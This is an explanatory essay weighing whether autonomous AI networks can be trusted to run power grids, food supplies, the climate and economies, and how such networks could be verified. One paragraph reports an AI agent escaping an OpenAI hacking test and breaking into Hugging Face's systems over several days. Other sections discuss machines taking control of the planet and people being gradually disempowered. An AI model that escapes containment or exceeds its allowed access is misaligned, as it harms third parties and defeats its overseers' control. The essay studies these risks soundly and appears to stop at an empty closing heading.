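# Whether autonomous computing networks can be trusted to run food, energy, climate and economic systems, and how they could be verified

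## What it means to hand a vital system to a computing network

A planetary-scale computing network is a set of linked sensors, data centres, software and AI agents whose decisions affect multiple countries and sectors. The parts already exist. Satellites and ocean buoys measure the planet, data centres turn the measurements into forecasts, and software uses the forecasts to buy power, route freight and trade shares. No such network yet has authority over a whole system that people depend on, such as a continent's electricity or a country's food supply. Writers who hope for one and writers who fear it therefore have to argue from smaller controllers that run today, simulations, and reasoning about what would change at a larger scale.

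The philosopher Benjamin Bratton calls this machinery "planetary-scale computation". *Planetary Sapience* describes it as an "accidental megastructure" that nobody designed as a whole, reaching from the mines of central Africa through data centres and undersea cables to the screens in people's hands. Bratton counts the knowledge of climate change among its products. He says its main commercial use for now is to predict what individual people will do next, and he would rather use it to manage the Earth deliberately. The network would then change the systems it measures, so its errors could affect those systems directly instead of only making the measurements wrong.

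### The control loop

Automatic steering needs a control loop, which repeatedly measures a system, compares it with a target, and acts. This is usually illustrated with a household thermostat. In *Thinking in Systems*, a primer on how such loops behave, Meadows describes a thermostat set to 18°C that turns the furnace on when the room falls below that temperature and off when it warms up again. Heat also leaks through the walls, faster as the room gets warmer, so in her model the room settles slightly below 18°C. On a very cold night, a badly insulated house can lose heat faster than the furnace supplies it, and the room goes cold even though every component is working. People cope easily enough by turning up the dial or putting on a jumper.

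Larger systems contain the same loop. Power grid operators measure the frequency of the current and generate more or less electricity in response. Supply chain managers track stocks and adjust orders. A central bank measures inflation and moves an interest rate. Anyone who managed the climate would measure global temperature and alter emissions, or perhaps the amount of sunlight that reaches the ground. In each case the controller has an objective, which is the quantity or condition that someone has told it to reach or maintain. But these systems also differ from the living-room example in many ways.

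Delay is the best understood of these changes. Meadows models a car dealer who wants enough cars on the lot to cover ten days of sales. Demand rises by 10 percent and stays there. Without delays, the stock moves smoothly to its new level. Meadows then adds three delays: the dealer averages five days of sales before she believes in a trend, makes up a third of any shortfall with each order, and waits five days for the factory to deliver. The stock now falls, overshoots and keeps swinging. Reacting faster doesn't fix this. When the dealer averages sales over two days instead of five, the swings get slightly worse, if anything. When she makes up shortfalls in two days instead of three, they get much worse, but when she takes six days, the swings shrink.

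A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a controller removes a fraction *k* of the gap between the system and its target at every step, but its reading is always one step old:

next gap = present gap − *k* × previous gap

Suppose a gap of 10 has persisted for a while. If *k* is 1, so that the controller corrects the whole measured gap, the gap runs 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10 and never settles. If *k* is ¼, it runs 10, 7.5, 5, 3.1, 1.9 and dies away. With an up-to-date reading, setting *k* to 1 would have closed the gap in one step. The right strength of response therefore depends on the length of the delay, and faster computers can't shorten a delay in a factory, a shipyard or an ocean. Meadows extends the dealership example to all the unsold cars in America, adds steel mills, jobs and share speculators, and calls the resulting interacting delays the primary cause of business cycles. A model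 of one car lot can't establish that, though the mechanism is real.

A power grid also has more objectives than a thermostat, which has only one. It has to be reliable, cheap and fair, and a tool that helps with one of these may do little for another. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes a simulation of a very cold week in Europe. AI that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent. AI that moved consumption to cheaper hours also improved reserves, but it had little effect on prices. Whether the load-shifting AI counts as a success depends on whether someone chose reserves or prices as the measure beforehand.

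Unlike a room with a thermostat, a vital system contains people who react to how it is controlled. Shoppers stock up when they expect rationing, and traders who work out a central bank's rule trade ahead of it. Professional operators react as well. When RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid and raised the number of operators with AI, the whole grid began to perform worse. Operators with AI chose from many more possible actions, and those without it struggled to understand what their neighbours were doing.

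*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard for equipment that people operate, requires designers to test a new automated component with the complete system, in a realistic operating environment, before anyone relies on it. A network that runs an economy or the climate can't be tested this way, because there is no spare economy or climate to try it on. Engineers can simulate a national grid and rehearse parts of it, but a controller for the whole grid gets its first complete test on the day it goes live.

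### Levels of authority

Delegation means giving a machine some degree of authority to act on a system, beyond asking it for advice. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the grading of this authority to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea work. The FAA also uses a ten-step scale. At the lowest step the machine gives no help, and the remaining steps fall into four groups. A phone's software update can illustrate all four.

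| Level of authority | The phone's update | Corresponding steps on the FAA's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | The phone shows that an update exists, and the owner does the rest | The system offers every option, a short list, or one suggestion |
| Act after approval | The phone installs the update when the owner taps "yes" | The system acts once the user approves |
| Act unless vetoed | The phone announces that it will install the update at 2 a.m. unless the owner cancels | The system gives the user a limited time to veto |
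| Act alone | The phone installs the update overnight without asking | The system acts, and tells the user always, on request, when it calculates a need to, or not at all |

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, and can let a much weaker one run unattended on a narrow task. So proof of a machine's skill does not settle how much autonomy it should have.

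The FAA recommends that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should do no more than suggest a preferred course of action. Read literally, that would limit any network to an advisory role on a national grid or a food supply. But RAND describes AI tools that are creating a grid which operates by the second, much faster than human operators can respond. If operators have only two seconds to veto an action, "act unless vetoed" is in practice "act alone". The FAA makes some room for this, because its general rule that automation should not override the user has an exception for cases where the user has no time to decide.

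On one of the newer scales for AI agents, in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent at the top level may pass part of its authority to subordinate agents. This matters for networks in particular, because a person who approved one program may then find ten others acting on that approval. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) has a related top level, where people set policies and the software makes the operating decisions. It classes failures at that level as gaps in accountability and governance. Since no person is making the individual decisions, a failure may not trace back to any one person's mistake.

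### Three kinds of machine

"AI runs it" can describe three different kinds of machine. Fixed-rule automation, such as the thermostat or a circuit breaker, follows instructions that a person wrote. The same input always produces the same action, and an inspector can read the rule. Each device is therefore easy to check on its own, although the car dealer's rule was also easy to read and still made her stock swing up and down.

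Developers build a learned controller by training a model on past records or simulated trials until it produces good settings for, say, a building's heating plant. The model may outperform any rule a person would have written, but it consists of a great many numerical weights, which an inspector cannot read as a rule. It can adjust only the controls its designers connected to it. Learned controllers are typically weak in unfamiliar situations, and RAND warns of erratic decisions during a natural disaster or another emergency that the training data barely covered.

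General AI agents can do a wider range of tasks than narrow AI. Feng and colleagues define an agent as software, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions within some environment. Most current agents use large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text. *SoK*, a survey of AI in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes these general-purpose systems from narrow AI by their ability to adapt to context, reason across different sources of information and use outside tools. An agent with access to a utility's software could draft a maintenance plan, write code or send a switching order, and nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

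The performance of one kind of machine is weak evidence about how another kind will perform. Circuit breakers' decades of reliable service don't justify trusting an agent that writes its own switching plan. It would also be a mistake to remove the breakers because an agent made mistakes in an office.

### Meeting the specification and doing harm

Before anyone can check a controller, someone has to write a specification that states precisely what the system must do and must never do. Verification means checking, by test, proof or inspection, whether the system meets the specification. Validation means checking whether the specification, and the model of the world behind it, fit reality and what people want.

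A hypothetical case from RAND shows how a controller can follow its instructions and still harm people. The controller is told to get the best performance out of a grid during a cold spell without overloading any line. Older homes waste energy, so diverting power away from them could improve the grid's performance, and a machine without human ethics would have no reason not to do it. Inspectors could review every decision afterwards and find that each line stayed within its limits and the performance score was as high as possible. The controller would pass verification while families in the draughtiest houses were freezing. Someone could add a clause to protect them, but only after noticing that it was missing, and checking the controller against its original instructions would not reveal the omission.

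The model behind a specification can also be wrong. For any model, Meadows suggests asking whether the real system would react the same way to the same inputs. If it would not, even a flawless proof about the model gives little assurance about the real system. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, therefore needs validation as much as verification.

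### The position in late 2026

Narrow automation is already widespread. Grid operators in the United States and abroad use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, according to RAND. Newer tools mostly advise human operators. The US energy department is funding AI that supports grid operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). One of its laboratories is testing such tools with Amazon, and a researcher there told AZoM that the aim is to "augment human oversight" (*PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*). General agents, by contrast, work for hours on their own, mainly on software and research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a person. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press account of METR's November update, in which the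 best models finish tasks that take a person about a working week. They do worse on work that needs judgment. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' work are also more modest. Its agents complete 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight, according to *OpenAI's AI Agents Already Complete 46% of Short Research Tasks on Their Own*, from the Russian technology site iXBT (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from workplace data of this sort that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do. The two sets of numbers measure different things, since a benchmark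 task usually has an answer that a program can check, and running a food system seldom does. No government or operator has publicly given a network authority over a whole vital system. But Thapa and colleagues find that infrastructure organisations are adopting generative and agentic AI faster than methods for assuring it are maturing.

### Three answers

People disagree about whether to hand over control, and they take three main positions. Some would do it because they think people already manage these systems badly and a well-built network could do better. Others would keep the decisions with people even where the network has the better record. A third group would hand over control within limits. Thapa and colleagues call one version of this "bounded deployment", which combines narrow permissions, human approval for certain actions, and a way to undo what the system has done.

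The three camps disagree partly over values and partly over questions that evidence can at least narrow. Can a network gather enough knowledge to run an economy when so much of that knowledge is in people's heads? Will an automatic controller hold a grid steady in conditions its designers never imagined? Who would set the target for a managed climate, and could anyone safely stop the machinery once it was running? If the software that moves food failed, would enough people still know how to do the work, and would the systems connected to it fail at the same time? All of these raise the more basic question of what testing, proof and inspection can establish about a failure that has not happened yet.

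## The case for handing over control

People already run the food supply and the power grid, and they are changing the climate without having planned to. Bratton, the scientist James Lovelock and the environmental scientist Lucas Joppa have all given reasons to think a network could manage these systems better. But they have very different machines in mind, and Joppa's would mostly answer questions.

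### From measuring the planet to managing it

Bratton builds his case on the discovery of climate change. Nobody can feel a global average temperature, so scientists have to calculate it using satellites, sensors and models. He uses the novelist Stanisław Lem's phrase "epistemological technology" for inventions that matter most because of what they reveal. Microscopes, he points out, revealed microbes that were already there and permanently changed how people who knew about them saw surfaces.

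Bratton then argues that because human activity caused the warming, the response will have to be "equally anthropogenic". He calls this deliberate management terraforming, a word that usually refers to making other planets habitable, and his tools for it include automation and geoengineering. He accepts that the machinery has serious drawbacks, but says that anyone who rejects it because of them must also consider "the price of natural intelligence", by which he means the long history of violence that produced human civilisation.

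The argument is weakest where it moves from knowledge to action. Microscopes helped doctors understand infection, but doctors still had to invent treatments and test them. Accurate measurements of warming likewise show only that a network can measure it. Bratton does not say who would set the network's targets, what it could do without approval, or how anyone would overrule it. He also writes that automation is "not primarily about autonomy", and he describes automated cities as places where machines keep repeating decisions that someone made earlier. Reading him as calling for a machine that governs the Earth by itself goes well beyond what he wrote.

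In Scientific American's *A Planetary Computer to Avert Environmental Disaster*, Joppa proposed a "planetary computer" resembling a search engine for the environment. A user could ask how many trees there are, where they are and how fast they are disappearing. At the time, nobody could answer these questions except coarsely and for a few dates. The proposal was urgent because the remaining carbon budget was perhaps 420 gigatons and the world had emitted 42 in the previous year, which left about ten years. Parts of the system already existed, including a project that counted trees across the United States and estimated how much carbon they could store.

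Joppa writes of algorithms that would "optimize" the planet's health, but he wants their results to go to human decision makers. His computer would therefore only advise, which is the lowest level of authority. It would be a controller if it could act on the results. He calls technology "not a silver bullet" and asks governments, not the computer, to put a price on carbon.

### Machines that need a cool planet

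James Lovelock originated Gaia theory, which treats living things and their surroundings as a single system that keeps the Earth habitable. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that today's AI systems would give rise to beings that think 10,000 times faster than people. He called them cyborgs and thought they would be good for the climate because they too would need a cool planet.

The sun gets hotter as it ages, and living things keep the Earth cooler, partly by removing carbon dioxide from the air. In *Gaia's Fever*, Lovelock puts the upper limit for any kind of life on an ocean planet at 47°C and says that even silicon-based intelligence could not cope above it. Intelligent machines would therefore have a selfish reason to keep forests and plankton alive. According to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, he also expected them to use geoengineering. If he is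 right, nobody would have to program the machines to want a stable climate.

But machines and people could both want a cool planet and still disagree about the temperature. The Earth's average is now about 15°C, 32 degrees below Lovelock's limit. An average of 25°C might be disastrous for farmers but tolerable for a machine. Lovelock partly answers this concern. He thinks an ageing planet needs a wide safety margin, because an asteroid or a huge eruption could disable its natural cooling, and he suggests that heating might start to feed on itself at around 30°C. A machine that planned far ahead might therefore want to stay well below the limit, although it would still need plankton more than people.

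In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an article adapted from his book, Lovelock says the machines will need the organic world "initially at least". He expects people to have about as much control over them as a pet has over its owner. He imagines cyborgs keeping collections of live humans to visit, as Londoners visit the plants at Kew Gardens, and he finds this future reassuring.

Lovelock predicted a change in which nobody decides to delegate control. In *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, Appleyard recalls editing Lovelock's book and quotes his view that the change "isn't a takeover of the world; it's an evolution". Lovelock's prediction rests on reasoning about machines that do not exist, and it offers no advice on whether a government should let software run its grid.

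### What later enthusiasts add

Later writers propose handing over more control. Sherman, in *Planetary Platform Automation*, draws on both Bratton and Gaia theory and calls for "operations without operators". She imagines a planetary mechanism in which carbon output sets prices automatically, so that nobody has to persuade countries and consumers to change their behaviour. It would run without human intervention and affect almost everything people buy, whereas Joppa wanted a carbon price that a government could vote to change.

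Turner (2025), in *Taming the Technosphere in an Age of AI Ascendency and Information Plenitude*, speculates that superintelligent AI might eventually make better choices about global governance than people could. Gardels, in *The Infrastructure Of Planetary Sapience*, sees two existing products as early steps towards a technology that keeps the planet in balance. Google's Earth AI answers questions about places, such as which Indian cities have the most vulnerable people in the path of a flood. Microsoft's Aurora, its developers say, beats the forecasts now in use for air quality, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical cyclones. Both are real achievements in analysis and forecasting, but neither product makes decisions such as whether to evacuate a city.

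In *AI Is The Key To Planetary Self-Awareness*, Gardels also warns that people could build their own hubris into the algorithms and end up managing nature from outside when they had meant to become part of it.

### Speed, complexity and the cost of refusing

Without the cyborgs and the terraforming, the case for handing over control has four steps:

1. Some decisions have to come faster than people can make them.
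2. The systems are too complex for any institution to follow.
3. Human management has its own record of famine, blackout and inaction.
4. If a network would do less harm than people do, then refusing to use it has a cost, and whoever refuses is responsible for that cost.

Speed matters most on a power grid. When supply and demand diverge, the frequency of the current begins to drift within moments, too soon for people to meet and decide what to do. Engineers calculate the rate of drift with the swing equation. Turner notes that machine learning is already effective at making automated decisions that match supply to demand. But many vital decisions are slow. A government choosing the size of its grain reserve or its emissions target for 2040 gains nothing by deciding in a microsecond. Reacting faster can also make a system less stable, as it did for the car dealer who corrected her stock too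 quickly and made it swing more. The need for speed therefore justifies handing over particular actions, and some of these need very little intelligence, such as cutting off a current with a circuit breaker, which follows a fixed rule.

Turner argues that the human brain cannot absorb information as fast as the world now produces it, while software can search through possible solutions more thoroughly. Sherman adds that sensible local decisions can produce a result that makes no sense as a whole. Her example is the car and the highway, where each new layer of the system built on the last until whole societies depended on fossil fuels.

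People clearly struggle to manage systems of this size, but that doesn't mean a network could manage them. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that much of the knowledge an economy depends on could never reach a central planner. Putting a network in charge could also leave two systems that no institution can understand, the original one and the network itself.

The climate is the clearest case of inaction. Joppa complained that emissions kept rising while governments met and made commitments, and Sherman describes a species that knows the climate is changing but cannot coordinate a response. This is stronger as a criticism of people than as an argument for a network, because a lack of intelligence may not be the problem. Turner himself says the bigger challenge is people's capacity and willingness to change. A government that ignores its scientists can ignore a computer just as easily,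 so the computer would make a difference only if it could overrule the government, which is a much larger proposal than better management.

Famines and blackouts need the same scrutiny. Better forecasts could save lives if a harvest failed unnoticed, but they would do little if an army was blocking the roads. Some blackouts also spread through automatic equipment that was working as designed, so human managers are not entirely to blame.

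The fourth step survives these objections, because refusing a better system really would do harm. The difficulty is in knowing whether it is better. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people's mistakes cost a country 10 units of damage a year. A network's everyday mistakes would cost only 2, but it might also suffer a rare collapse that cost 1,000. If *p* is the chance of a collapse in any year, the two are equally bad when

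10 = 2 + 1,000 × *p*

which gives a *p* of 0.008, or one collapse in 125 years. At one in 200 years the country should hand over control, and at one in 50 it should refuse. In either case it would probably see ten excellent years first.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The argument from complexity also has a mathematical form. In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook on the science of control and communication. It contains the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of different states something can be in. Ashby described regulation as a game in which the world makes a move, the regulator responds, and the two moves together determine the outcome. A good regulator keeps the outcome the same whatever the world does.

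A clock with one hand makes a simple example. Something pushes the hand to any of the 12 hours, and a controller tries to bring it back to the same place every time. The controller has only three responses: it can leave the hand alone, turn it back one hour, or turn it back two. This is the best it can do:

| The hand is at | The controller's responses, in the same order | The hand ends at |
|---|---|---|
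| 1, 2 or 3 | Leave it, back one hour, back two hours | 1 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | Leave it, back one hour, back two hours | 4 |
| 7, 8 or 9 | Leave it, back one hour, back two hours | 7 |
| 10, 11 or 12 | Leave it, back one hour, back two hours | 10 |

Four outcomes remain, and no strategy can reduce them further. If the controller always made the same response, 12 different pushes would leave the hand in 12 different places, so each response can bring the hand to a given hour after only one of those pushes. With three responses, at most three pushes can end at the same hour, so the 12 pushes must end at no fewer than four different hours. A controller would need 12 responses to bring the hand to 1 every time.

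In general:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Ashby usually measures variety as a logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction. In bits, where one bit is a yes-or-no choice, the 12 pushes have a variety of 3.58 and the three responses have a variety of 1.58. The difference is 2 bits, or four outcomes.

Ashby concluded that if the regulator of a large system has a fixed capacity, rearranging its internal parts cannot get it past that limit. An economist with limited means may have to choose which of an economy's problems to work on and leave the others alone. Ashby even applied the law to Hitler, whose control over Germany many people called total, writing that as a regulator a dictator amounts to "just 1 man-power, and no more".

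### What the law supports

One argument for handing over control is that vital systems face an enormous number of disturbances, and a computing network could respond in far more ways than a small group of officials can.

However, the law is certain because it is narrow. Ashby said that it "owes nothing to experiment", because it is a theorem about what can fit into a table. *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls it "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as a general truth about the world may miss other ways to build a good controller.

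One way to make a system easier to control is to make it less sensitive to disturbances. Suppose a clock hand can be pushed to any of twelve positions, but notches make it settle in the same place whether it is pushed to 1 or 2, and likewise for 3 and 4, and so on. There are now six positions, and a controller that can move the hand back by zero, one or two notches leaves only two outcomes. A grain store or a reservoir works in much the same way, since it absorbs a bad month before anyone has to respond. Heylighen and Joslyn make this point in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, where they reject the popular version of the law, that a controller always needs as much variety as its surroundings. A bacterium searching for food copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

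Ashby's other options are to accept a wider range of outcomes or to discover that the disturbances are less independent than they looked. If a drought always brings low rivers and high demand for cooling, a grid operator can plan for one kind of event instead of three.

The law doesn't require a central controller either. Lovelock's best-known model, Daisyworld, keeps its temperature roughly constant without one. Appleyard describes how Lovelock and Andrew Watson simulated it in 1983 as a planet with only black and white daisies. Black daisies absorb light and warm the planet, while white ones reflect it and cool the planet. When the sun gets hotter, white daisies spread and bring the temperature down. When the sun cools, black daisies spread and bring it back up.

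Separate parts also make a controller easier to design. Ashby considers a machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible values. That makes about 10⁷⁰ combinations, far too many to try. If each input affects only its own part of the machine, a designer can set them one at a time, which takes at most 1,250 trials (50 × 25).

A controller does not need to learn, either. The clock's controller could follow a 12-line card. A wide range of responses does not help a controller that picks the wrong ones or confuses its neighbours, as the operators with AI did in RAND's grid simulations.

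Ashby's law comes closest to supporting a full handover when it is applied to human approval. A regulator can correct no more than the information passing through it allows. In one exercise, Ashby describes a general facing ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for 12 hours a day, or 360,000 bits against the enemy's 10 million. Even with perfect intelligence reports, he couldn't personally answer every move. Someone who had to approve each action of a planetary network would be in the same position.

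Generals set the aim, leave most decisions to officers, and keep a few for themselves. Ashby allows for the same division of labour in machines, with one party choosing the target and a separate regulator achieving it. Grid operators could let software balance supply and demand every second and still require a person to approve any plan to cut power to a city.

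## The case for refusing and the case for limits

One compromise is to let software balance a grid while a person decides whether to cut off a city's power. This works only if people give the software the right goal and step in quickly if the goal proves wrong. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), doubted that people could reliably do either.

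### Machines faster than their owners

Wiener used a checkers program to dispute the belief, held by many of his contemporaries, that nothing comes out of a machine except what someone has put into it, so its owner can always step in. The program compared the games it had won with those it had lost, and changed how much weight it gave to things like captured pieces. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it.

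The warning doesn't depend on clever machines, though. A machine only has to be faster than the people correcting it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing in the factory has broken. The size of the loss is a matter of multiplication:

damage = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

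Suppose the factory makes 1,000 more bottles a day than anyone will buy. After 180 days the owner has 180,000 unsold bottles. With machinery ten times as fast, he would have that many in 18 days. An off switch helps only with the last of the three delays. Wiener compared the problem of noticing to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work well but send back no information about where the limbs are, so the patient can't stand up. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but lack the information needed to know when to press it.

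Wiener concluded that if people can't interrupt a machine in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This condition doesn't forbid such machines, but for a vital system it comes close to a refusal, because it is so hard to write down everything that people want from a food supply or a power grid. For example, the purpose given to RAND's imaginary controller looked sensible until someone considered who lived in the draughtiest houses, which it left cold.

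*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, an AI agent escaped from an OpenAI test of hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agent had taken over several days without step-by-step human direction. In DeBardeleben's reading, the agent kept pursuing its objective after the barriers around the test had failed. The case shows how much a machine can do before anyone stops it, but not how often a grid controller would misbehave, because OpenAI had told this agent to hack and had weakened its tendency to refuse.

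### Accidents that no design removes

Even a controller with the right purpose could be part of a disaster. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems are prone to catastrophe however well people build their components. Chin's summary of the theory in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes these systems as highly complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that trouble spreads from one part to the next before anyone can do much about it. Minor failures can then combine into a catastrophe even though each component seems to be working as intended. Such accidents are "normal" because they come from the structure of the system, though they may be rare.

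Engineers can't simply design away dangerous combinations of faults. If a network had 1,000 parts, and each had a small, unrelated fault on one day in a thousand, at least two parts would be faulty at once on about one day in four. The 1,000 parts could form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. Most of these combinations would be harmless, but nobody could test them all to find the ones that aren't. A planetary network would have far more than 1,000 parts, and safety devices would add still more combinations.

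Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, apply the idea to infrastructure that uses AI. They point out that failures in power and communications often spread to other services. They also expect AI to behave unpredictably when it has no adequate rules for the conditions it faces. It may do nothing, fall back on a brittle routine, or keep repeating an earlier response as the situation changes.

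However, Perrow's theory is about how a system is put together, so it applies whether people or computers run the system. Grids and supply chains with human managers are already complex and tightly coupled. If Perrow is right, they too will have accidents that no design can prevent, and refusing to build an autonomous network won't prevent those accidents either. People are also poor safeguards in some of the situations where safeguards matter most. Sharma and Pursiainen cite research which found that people in a crisis misjudge more often, notice less and tolerate less complexity.

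Opponents of a handover can reply that a planetary network would make the problem worse. It would add learned models that nobody can read as rules, and it would connect food, power and transport more closely, so trouble in one would reach the others sooner. People work slowly, which leaves some time to catch mistakes. A clerk who receives an order for 40,000 tonnes of wheat instead of 4,000 may phone to check whether it is a typing error. People can also improvise when the plan no longer fits, which Sharma and Pursiainen count among the main advantages people have over machines.

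This is a good argument against having one network run everything. It is less convincing against automation in general, because some automatic devices loosen the coupling. A circuit breaker, for example, isolates a fault from the rest of the grid faster than any person could. Perrow's theory is therefore a reason to keep systems separate, but it does not settle whether people or machines should operate each one.

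### When the network works well

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society to AI systems even if those systems do exactly what their owners ask. The paper covers AI across the economy, culture and government, and a network that ran vital systems would be one part of that.

They begin by asking why institutions serve people even moderately well. Part of the answer is deliberate pressure, such as voting, striking and boycotting, but they think a larger part is that institutions can't function without people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income pays for labour and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, so the economy is mostly people making things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas gain by supplying it, and because the buyer also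 does work that somebody will pay for.

Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is one reason states came to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse an order.

Delegating work to machines reduces the need for human workers. Employers can then ignore a strike, and a government can live on taxes from the machines' profits. The closest thing to a historical test is the "rentier state", which gets its money from oil or a similar source. Such states depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less responsive to them. Similarly, engineers who run a power grid have some hold over a government that mistreats them, and they would lose it if the grid ran itself.

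The next steps in the argument are reasons the loss might be hard to reverse. Where markets or governments already reward harmful behaviour, AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Attempts to fix the problem can also move it elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes the machines and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, those people can eat, but they now rely on a state that no longer needs them.

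Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people grow richer but lose their say over what the economy is for. In the more extreme one, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities, even though the economy is wealthy. The researchers think this could end in human extinction.

People could gradually lose influence over these systems even if no individual machine misbehaved. Every controller could meet its specification, so inspectors who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. A good safety record would even speed up the loss, since people would hand over more control. Any comparison of the damage done by human managers and by a network would have to include this loss of influence, which doesn't appear in counts of blackouts or famines.

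The argument is a long chain of reasoning, and nobody has seen an economy that doesn't need workers. Oil states are only a rough guide. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still is. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more generally that the account contains plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows them down, so that in it society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view people would organise, and might do so early, because they respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, customers who wrongly believe a bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money.

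Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance. They expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of the money on influencing politicians and public opinion, and they think AI surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grow. The disagreement is largely about timing. Workers who object while an employer still needs them have strong bargaining power, which they may lose if they wait. Jedlička draws on the history of earlier technologies, which shows that people can redirect an invention. But those societies still needed their workers, so it's unclear from that history what would happen in one that didn't.

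### Governing by experiment

A network could treat people as test subjects even if they kept their jobs and votes. In *A Government of Agents*, Halpern (2026) uses "agentic governance" to mean handing decisions to automated systems on the assumption that the planet is in permanent crisis and too complex for human minds. She argues that debate should come before action in a democracy, whereas government by experiment "acts first and assesses afterward".

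Networks experiment because records can show that two things go together without showing that one causes the other. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued that the solution was to run experiments, ideally all the time. This does little harm on a website, which can show two versions of a page to different visitors. A network that learned to distribute food by experiment would have to give some towns a worse arrangement to find out which one worked better.

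One of Halpern's examples is a 2021 demonstration video from Palantir, which sells data software to armies and governments. In an invented crisis in the Taiwan Strait, the software spots a suspicious group of fishing boats, simulates several responses and helps move drones and ships, all in 90 seconds. A human analyst asks questions and sees a set of possible actions, but the software has already interpreted the situation. The video is advertising, and Halpern leaves open whether the product works as promised. Still, it shows how a person can formally make a decision after a machine has selected all the options.

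Some learned weather models now beat physics-based ones at short range, but they find patterns without explaining them. She also worries that a government could use these models to prepare for hurricanes without ever discussing why hurricanes are getting worse.

Human governments also experiment. A central bank changes its interest rate and waits to see what happens, though its officials have to give reasons and answer questions. Many of the products Halpern discusses only forecast or advise. But her complaint would be hard to answer if a network ran an economy or the climate, because the network's first full trial would involve everyone.

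She makes a partial exception for Destination Earth, the European Union's project to build a "digital twin" of the planet, a simulation kept up to date with incoming data. National bodies deliberate over the project and fund it, and its results are meant to be public. So she objects mainly to who runs the experiment and who can question it. On that point she is close to people who would accept a network under the right controls.

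### Neither full automation nor an off switch

Sharma and Pursiainen think it is a mistake to rely on either full automation or a simple human override. AI can handle variation that resembles its training data, but the worst crises don't resemble that data. People understand context better, but stress and a flood of alerts can overwhelm them, and they may be out of practice when a crisis comes. Sharma and Pursiainen propose "bounded autonomy", in which operators decide in advance which decisions a machine may make and how closely people will supervise each kind. Operators can switch arrangements as conditions change.

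| Arrangement | What people do | Where Sharma and Pursiainen would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Design the safety limits, then stay out of routine operation | Balancing a grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and take over if necessary | Predicting which equipment needs maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Approve each important action before it happens | Restoring a service after a failure |
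| Human in command | Set the goals, limits and rules | Managing a disaster or an unexpected crisis |

One organisation could use all four at once. For example, a farm robot could weed a field under light supervision but need approval for an action that might affect the food supply. The paper would allow more autonomy only where people can monitor the machine, interrupt it and regain control in time.

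The proposal is based on official standards and earlier research and hasn't been tested on a running system. It would let machines act alone to stop a cascading power failure but put people in command of a large-scale one. Switching between these arrangements looks like the hardest part, because a cascading failure could become a large-scale one within minutes. The AI is poorly suited to recognising that change if its training never covered such an event. A fixed rule might do better, such as calling in the crisis team whenever a set number of sensors stop reporting, but somebody has to think of the rule beforehand and may not foresee every kind of failure.

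### Narrow permissions and second approvals

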